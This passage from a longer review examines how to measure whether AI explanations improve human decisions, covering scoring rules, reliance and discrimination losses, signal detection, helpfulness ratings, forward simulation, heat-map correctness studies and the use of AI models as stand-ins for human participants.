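A scoring rule lets the framework account for the stakes, which are not reflected in simple counts of right and wrong answers. Guo, Ustun and Hullman give the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. Suppose a biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth 0.2 either way. The physician should then order a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. If the chance is 25%, accepting a recommendation to biopsy is the right decision, even though three out of four such patients will be healthy.

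But the choice of scoring rule can also produce misleading results. In the re-arrest study, Guo, Wu and colleagues scored answers as 1 minus the squared error, and concluded that people were better at giving probabilities than yes-or-no answers. Someone who correctly believes that a defendant has a 67% chance of re-arrest will score 0.67 on average by answering "yes" and 0.78 by answering "67%". Even a person who always answers "50%" will score 0.75. The higher scores for probabilities therefore don't show that people were better at that task. A fairer comparison is with unaided people scored by the same rule. Advice improved the probabilities but made little difference to the yes-or-no answers.

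The outcome in the data may also differ from what people are trying to judge. In *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, Guerdan, Holstein and Wu argue that people think about broad questions, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, while models predict narrower outcomes. Re-arrest, for example, also depends on where the police patrol. Someone who overrules a model for this reason may appear to under-rely on it, although she is answering a different question.

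#### An estimate of what anyone could have known

The benchmark is the hardest part to estimate. If every review is different, the data don't directly show how often the model is right on reviews of a given kind. The main charts in the 2024 paper use an estimate that assumes the ideal decision-maker knew each observed outcome in advance. Guo, Wu and colleagues describe this as an upper bound that overfits the data.

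In the worked example, such a decision-maker would get all 100 reviews right. Someone who used all the available information perfectly and scored 76 would then have a discrimination loss of (100 − 76) ÷ (100 − 60), or 0.6. This counts mistakes that nobody could have foreseen against people, which is the problem the framework was meant to solve. It also makes discrimination look like the main source of loss when it may not be.

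The authors therefore repeated the analysis with a lower bound. They grouped similar cases into clusters, found the better choice for each cluster, and checked the results on data they had set aside. They report that their conclusions held, including that discrimination loss was much larger than reliance loss in the LSAT experiment. But they describe splitting the data at random, and with only 20 LSAT questions, every question would probably appear in both halves. The check might therefore not detect a decision-maker who had in effect memorised the answers. Setting aside whole questions would be a stronger test.

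The benchmark can also be too low. A doctor may notice something about a patient that isn't in the records, and a benchmark based only on the records would leave it out. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest testing whether people's own decisions improve on what the recorded information can predict. If they do, the benchmark should include those decisions.

A small gap between benchmark and baseline makes the losses hard to compare between tasks. If the model in the example were right on 48% of long reviews instead of 30%, choosing case by case would gain only 1.6 right answers over always following the model. For someone who followed the model in a random 60% of cases, the shortfall from the benchmark would drop from 24 right answers to about 15, but the discrimination loss would rise from 1.5 to 9.6. Papers should therefore report the scores alongside the losses.

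### The comparison with signal detection theory

Signal detection theory makes a similar separation without an ideal decision-maker. It describes how well a person or machine can tell a signal from noise. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that it treats this sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"), separately from the threshold for responding. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice by treating right advice as the signal. Let H be the share of right advice that people follow when they disagree with the model, and F the share of wrong advice. Then

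d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A positive c means that they tend to reject advice, and a negative c that they tend to accept it.

The two approaches give different results for the hotel reviews in the worked example:

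| How the reader follows the model | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On all short reviews and no long ones | 76 | 0 | 0 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| On 90%, chosen as well as possible | 64 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.71 | −1.29 |
| On a random 60% | 52 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| On a random 90% | 58 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | −1.28 |

The two readers who follow the model at random can't tell the reviews apart, so d′ is zero for both. Their discrimination losses differ only because the one who follows the model more often has fewer chances to choose badly. This makes d′ the better measure here for comparing skill between groups with different reliance levels.

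But d′ also differs between the first two readers, who both know exactly which reviews the model is good at. The formula assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong advice each follow a normal curve, but this example has only two types of review. Discrimination loss doesn't need that assumption and is zero for both readers. Unlike d′, the framework also shows how much room for improvement is left and how serious each mistake is.

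In Berger and colleagues' 10 datasets, people adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice about 20% of the time, on average. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.4, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.6, so they were also reluctant to change their answers. Which problem mattered more varied by task. Berger and colleagues compared advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks ties. For hotel reviews, people with advice could have matched that procedure just by accepting more advice. For book reviews, where people were already about 88% accurate alone, they would have needed to become much better at telling right advice from wrong. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 conditions, but the explanations had no consistent effect on d′ or c.

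## Do ratings or tests of understanding measure explanation quality better?

The measures so far are all based on people's decisions, but researchers also ask participants to rate an explanation or test what they have learned about the model from it. Ratings are easy to collect and need no answer key, but they poorly predict whether an explanation improves decisions. Tests of understanding give better evidence that people have learned how a model works, although someone can pass one and still accept the model's mistakes.

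### Ratings of helpfulness

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to imagine publishing verdicts on claims, such as that a windmill could never generate the energy it took to build. Everyone saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty, and two evidence documents they could open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain. A control group instead saw a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

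| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Participants who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People rated both explanations significantly more helpful than the restated verdict, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the model's verdicts overall (p = 0.164). Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the study and adds that over-reliance did not differ significantly either (p = 0.307). In each group, people used right verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so there is no sign that the explanations helped them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Smaller effects are still possible,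 since the two kinds of explanation differed by 7 points in how often people used wrong verdicts.

However, the ratings may have been right. People with explanations were less likely to open all the documents, but they judged the verdicts about as well as people without them. An explanation that saves reading helps in a way that reliance measures don't capture. To check whether the explanations saved time, a researcher would need to compare how long people in each group took.

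Ratings of trust were more closely related to behaviour. People who trusted the AI more also used its verdicts more often (r = 0.43). The paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups, but these can't be right if the groups had similar levels of trust, as it also reports. The three figures average −0.29, which is the paper's overall correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they are probably the group correlations for use of the evidence.

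Ratings and performance differ partly because people tend to rate an explanation by the answer that comes with it. In an earlier study, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people judge an AI's answers to eight questions about short texts. Half of the answers were wrong. For example, when asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death, the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" instead of "Khagan". Most groups saw explanations, which always supported the AI's answer.

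Participants rated explanations of right answers as better and more helpful than explanations of wrong ones, and whether the answer was right affected ratings more consistently than the type of explanation did. This is partly reasonable, because an argument for a wrong answer is likely to contain a flaw. But participants accepted 261 of the 544 wrong answers, so they often missed the flaw or didn't think it mattered.

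In one study, people judged answers least accurately with the explanations they rated most helpful. On a five-point scale, participants rated words highlighted by other people 1.2 points more helpful than words highlighted by integrated gradients, a method for calculating which words influenced a model. They judged 72% of answers correctly with the human highlights and 81% with the calculated ones. People who saw no highlights judged 79% correctly. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the calculated highlights were better, but it also gives no evidence that the higher-rated highlights helped people judge more accurately.

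Participants who found the explanations more helpful judged the answers less accurately (r = −0.26), and trust had a stronger negative correlation with accuracy (r = −0.38). This is partly because half of the answers were wrong, so someone who always trusted the AI would be right only half of the time. If 95% of the answers had been right, trusting participants would have done well, and the correlations might have been positive.

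Asking several questions about an explanation doesn't necessarily produce several independent measures. In Schuff and colleagues' earlier study, 75 people rated 15 question-answering systems, five people per system. They separately rated how usable the system was and whether its explanations helped them decide if an answer was correct and understand how the model had reached it. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, put all three ratings in the same group, so people may have been reporting a general impression each time.

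The score that ranks these systems on a public leaderboard fell into a different group. Its correlation with the ratings also weakened, from moderately positive among older systems to low or negative among newer ones. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. These estimates are rough because each system had so few raters. The study also compared ratings only with automatic scores, so it can't show whether either identifies the explanations that help people find wrong answers.

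Participants can also rate an explanation that they have hardly read. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. In one trial, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that trial, so participants had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, accuracy still rose from 65.5% before people saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards.

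A 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues compared ratings with performance directly. As mentioned earlier, people rated one decision aid as more helpful but did better with the other. Spillner and colleagues report that the experiment also tested proxy tasks, such as predicting what an AI will say, which are simpler than the real decisions they stand in for. Neither the ratings nor the proxy task results predicted how well people did on the real decisions.

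Researchers still have a reason to collect ratings. As Schuff and colleagues point out, people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them.

### Agreeing with a decision or with its reasons

A rating of agreement can hide whether someone liked an AI's decision or its reasons. Park and colleagues separated the two in their study of everyday dilemmas. They used a questionnaire about values to infer which decision each participant would favour. These are the shares of choices that went to each of the three AI advisors:

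| Recommended the decision that their values favoured? | Argued from their values? | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Yes | No | 29% |
| No | Yes | 40% |

Park and colleagues conclude that shared reasons are particularly important when people seek advice. The comparisons that change only the reasons or only the recommended decision support a narrower conclusion. When two advisors recommended the same favoured decision for different reasons, participants chose them about equally often (p = 0.54). When two advisors argued from the same values but recommended opposite decisions, participants preferred the advisor who opposed the decision their values favoured, by 8.3 percentage points (p = 0.006).

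This suggests that people wanted to hear the other side, at least when it appealed to something they cared about. A fourth advisor, recommending the opposite decision and arguing from the other value, would have shown whether appealing to participants' own values mattered. The researchers prepared replies from such an advisor but did not show them to participants.

Participants' preference for an opposing view weakened when they chose advisors for new tasks without seeing the advisors' replies. The advisor that shared both their view and their reasons gained 12.9 points relative to the one that shared only their reasons (p = 0.001). Participants chose no advisor in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act for them.

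The study measured whom people wanted to ask for advice, not whether they would take it. The researchers also did not ask participants what they would do in each dilemma, so some may have preferred the decision that seemed to conflict with their measured values. Studies of explanations can avoid this ambiguity by asking people separately what they would decide and whether they accept the reasons given.

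### How forward simulation works

Forward simulation tests what people have learned about a model by asking them to predict its output. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Participants study a series of cases with the model's output for each. Some of them also see explanations.
2. They then see new cases without the model's output and predict what it will be.
3. The researcher counts how many of each participant's predictions match the model's actual output.
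4. The researcher compares people who trained with explanations to people who trained without them.

The third step uses the same formula as the agreement rate, but participants can't see the model's output when they answer. Otherwise, they could get a perfect score by copying it without understanding the model.

An explanation can reveal the output too. If it highlights a film review's compliments in green, people can easily guess that the model classed the review as positive. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), a large earlier study, therefore hid the explanations as well during the test. Participants could look back at the training examples, so that the test depended less on memory.

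Even when the output is hidden, someone who knows the subject can predict it by solving the task herself if the model is usually right. For two of their three tasks, Colin and colleagues prevented this by choosing images so that the model was wrong on half of them.

The first task used a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families, and the third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused. Participants had three rounds of training with five images each, and predicted the model's output for seven new images after each round. These are the average shares of correct predictions over the three rounds for four of the eight groups:

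| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heat map unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Saliency and Grad-CAM are both methods for marking the parts of an image that influenced a model. Colin and colleagues define a method's usefulness as

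usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM's usefulness is 82.5 ÷ 61.6, or 1.34. Grad-CAM had no significant benefit for leaves, where Saliency worked best, and none of the six methods tested helped with foxes. So a method that works well on one task may be of little use on another.

Colin and colleagues also scored the methods for faithfulness by removing the pixels each method ranked most important and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. These scores did not predict which methods helped people, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. Six methods and three tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the results give no reason to substitute faithfulness scores for testing people.

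The researchers suggest that heat maps fail when people need to know what the model detects in part of an image, and not just which part it uses. Someone who learns that a model uses a fox's ears still doesn't know which ear shape it associates with kit foxes. In the husky task, people only had to notice that the heat map covered the snow.

### An experiment that varied only correctness

Methods like Saliency and Grad-CAM differ in how complicated their heat maps are, as well as in faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this confound by making their own heat maps, which looked alike but differed in how accurately they marked the relevant part of an image.

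The researchers showed 200 people line charts that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line wandered up and down at random, with an extra peak (class A) or valley (class B) added at a random place. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help, and participants couldn't work out the rule from what they already knew. The researchers used no real model and assigned the classes by the added feature, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be.

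For one group, the heat map was centred on the added peak or valley. For the other three, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered this feature. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 more without it. They could see the heat map throughout, but it showed only where to look, so they still had to work out that a peak there meant class A.

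| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Mean accuracy in the test | Standard deviation | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, because fewer people could predict the AI accurately. The rest scored near chance in every group. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near 50%, the score expected from guessing. Some people still scored highly when explanations were 85% correct, but nobody scored above 75% when they were 70% or 55% correct.

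The standard deviations fit this pattern. If everyone had guessed on all 20 predictions, the standard deviation would have been about 11 points, which is close to the figures for the two lowest levels. It was much larger at 100% because participants were split between those who could predict the AI and those who could not. It would therefore be a mistake to take the mean of 69% as a sign that most participants understood the AI fairly well.

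Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold between 100% and 70% explanation correctness, below which further errors make little difference. Their main evidence is that people's accuracy hardly fell when correctness dropped from 70% to 55%, where they could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. But people at 70% were already only 4.4 points above chance, so a 10-point fall would have put them below chance. The results may only show that accuracy had little room to fall.

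Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% than at 100%, but the comparison was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. The experiment also had no group without heat maps, so it can't show whether a partly correct explanation is better or worse than none.

People who predicted the AI accurately did not always describe its rule correctly. Of the 23 accurate predictors who were given fully correct explanations, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described some other pattern and 2 described none. Some of the other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words.

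Participants also rated the explanations on five questions. Their answers correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with accuracy (0.24 at most). In the group whose explanations were 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were hardly better than guesses. Ratings were clearly related to accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43). Researchers working with a real model usually can't tell whether its explanations are fully correct.

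### Predicting a model and catching its errors

Suppose a model sorts leaves into two plant families and is right 70% of the time. After training, a participant can predict all of its outputs, so she scores 100% on forward simulation. But unless she knows something about leaves, she can't tell which 30% are wrong, and if she accepts every output, she catches no errors. A botanist who has never seen the model might be unable to predict its outputs but still reject every wrong label.

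People who learn a model's rule can use it to spot errors if they also know the subject. Someone who discovers that a model associates snow with wolves can expect it to mislabel a husky in the snow, because she can recognise a husky. Chen and colleagues' theorem implies more generally that explanations expose errors only to people who have some relevant intuition.

Neither of these experiments tested whether people could catch errors. Colin and colleagues deliberately left out the true labels, and Baer and colleagues' simulated AI was never wrong, so a correct heat map was right about both the AI and the task. If a real model has learned a bad rule, a faithful explanation will be right about the model but wrong about the task. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice a flawed rule when the explanation shows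 it.

A faithful explanation may also fail to help anyone. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all the model's parameters would be completely faithful but too complex for a person to understand. Even a simple heat map can be confusing. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants described only the highlighted areas, not the line underneath.

### AI models in place of participants

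Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers have tried running them on AI models. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published human studies for 14 multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. Depending on the study, the models used explanations to learn a rule, make decisions with an AI's advice, or improve another model's training data. They also rated how willing they would be to follow suggestions for getting a loan and to watch recommended films.

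The researchers compared how the models and people ranked the options in each study, such as different types of explanation. They did not expect the scores themselves to match. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.88 across models, and from 0.51 for the loan study to 0.76 for the film study.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, and three of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human ranking, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would score 0.5 or more half of the time.

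The human rankings are also uncertain, although Kenny and colleagues treated them as fixed. In the study of learning a rule, people's average accuracy was 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% in the three conditions, so another sample might easily have produced a different order. The study of decisions with AI advice, Valerie Chen and colleagues' think-aloud experiment, had only 26 participants. Kenny and colleagues left its second task out of their main results because the models did so well without advice that explanations had little room to help.

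Kenny and colleagues give a condition under which the rankings should match. Let h₁ and h₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the AI model's estimates of those scores. If h₁ is higher than h₂, the model is certain to rank the explanations correctly when

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out, so a model can rank two explanations correctly even if it gets their scores wrong. But the smaller the difference between the explanations, the less error it takes to reverse their ranking. AI models are therefore more reliable for comparing very different explanations than for choosing between two versions of the same one.

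AI models are also a poor substitute for human participants when the result depends on differences between people. Repeated answers from one model vary, but Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this variation may not resemble the differences in expertise and attention among human participants. If an AI model replaced the participants in the line-chart experiment, its answers might rank the four levels of correctness in the right order without showing that even perfect explanations helped only some people.

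Kenny and colleagues recommend using AI models alongside human studies, for example to choose which explanations to test on people. The evidence supports that limited use. It doesn't yet show that AI models can predict how often people will accept wrong advice, because the researchers' test of reliance compared only the accuracy of decisions.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

The right measure depends on what the explanation is for:

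| Purpose | Main measure | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading people to follow a model | Difference in agreement rates | Randomly assigned groups that see the same predictions with different explanations |
| Understanding the model | Accuracy in forward simulation | Hidden outputs and a group trained without explanations |
| Catching the model's errors | Share of wrong predictions rejected, reported with the share of right ones accepted | Known answers and enough wrong predictions |
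| Making better decisions | Accuracy or payoff of final decisions | Known answers, a group without explanations, and cases like those people will face |

An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on snow needs to understand the model, whether or not she agrees with its labels. A news organisation that checks claims with AI needs its staff to catch errors. It could also collect ratings to learn whether staff would keep using the explanations, but it shouldn't treat a high rating as evidence that they will notice a wrong verdict.

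A study of how well people catch errors needs many wrong predictions, as in the claim-checking experiment. A study of whether people make better decisions needs wrong predictions to appear about as often as they will in practice, because an explanation that makes people more sceptical may help with an unreliable model and do harm with an accurate one.
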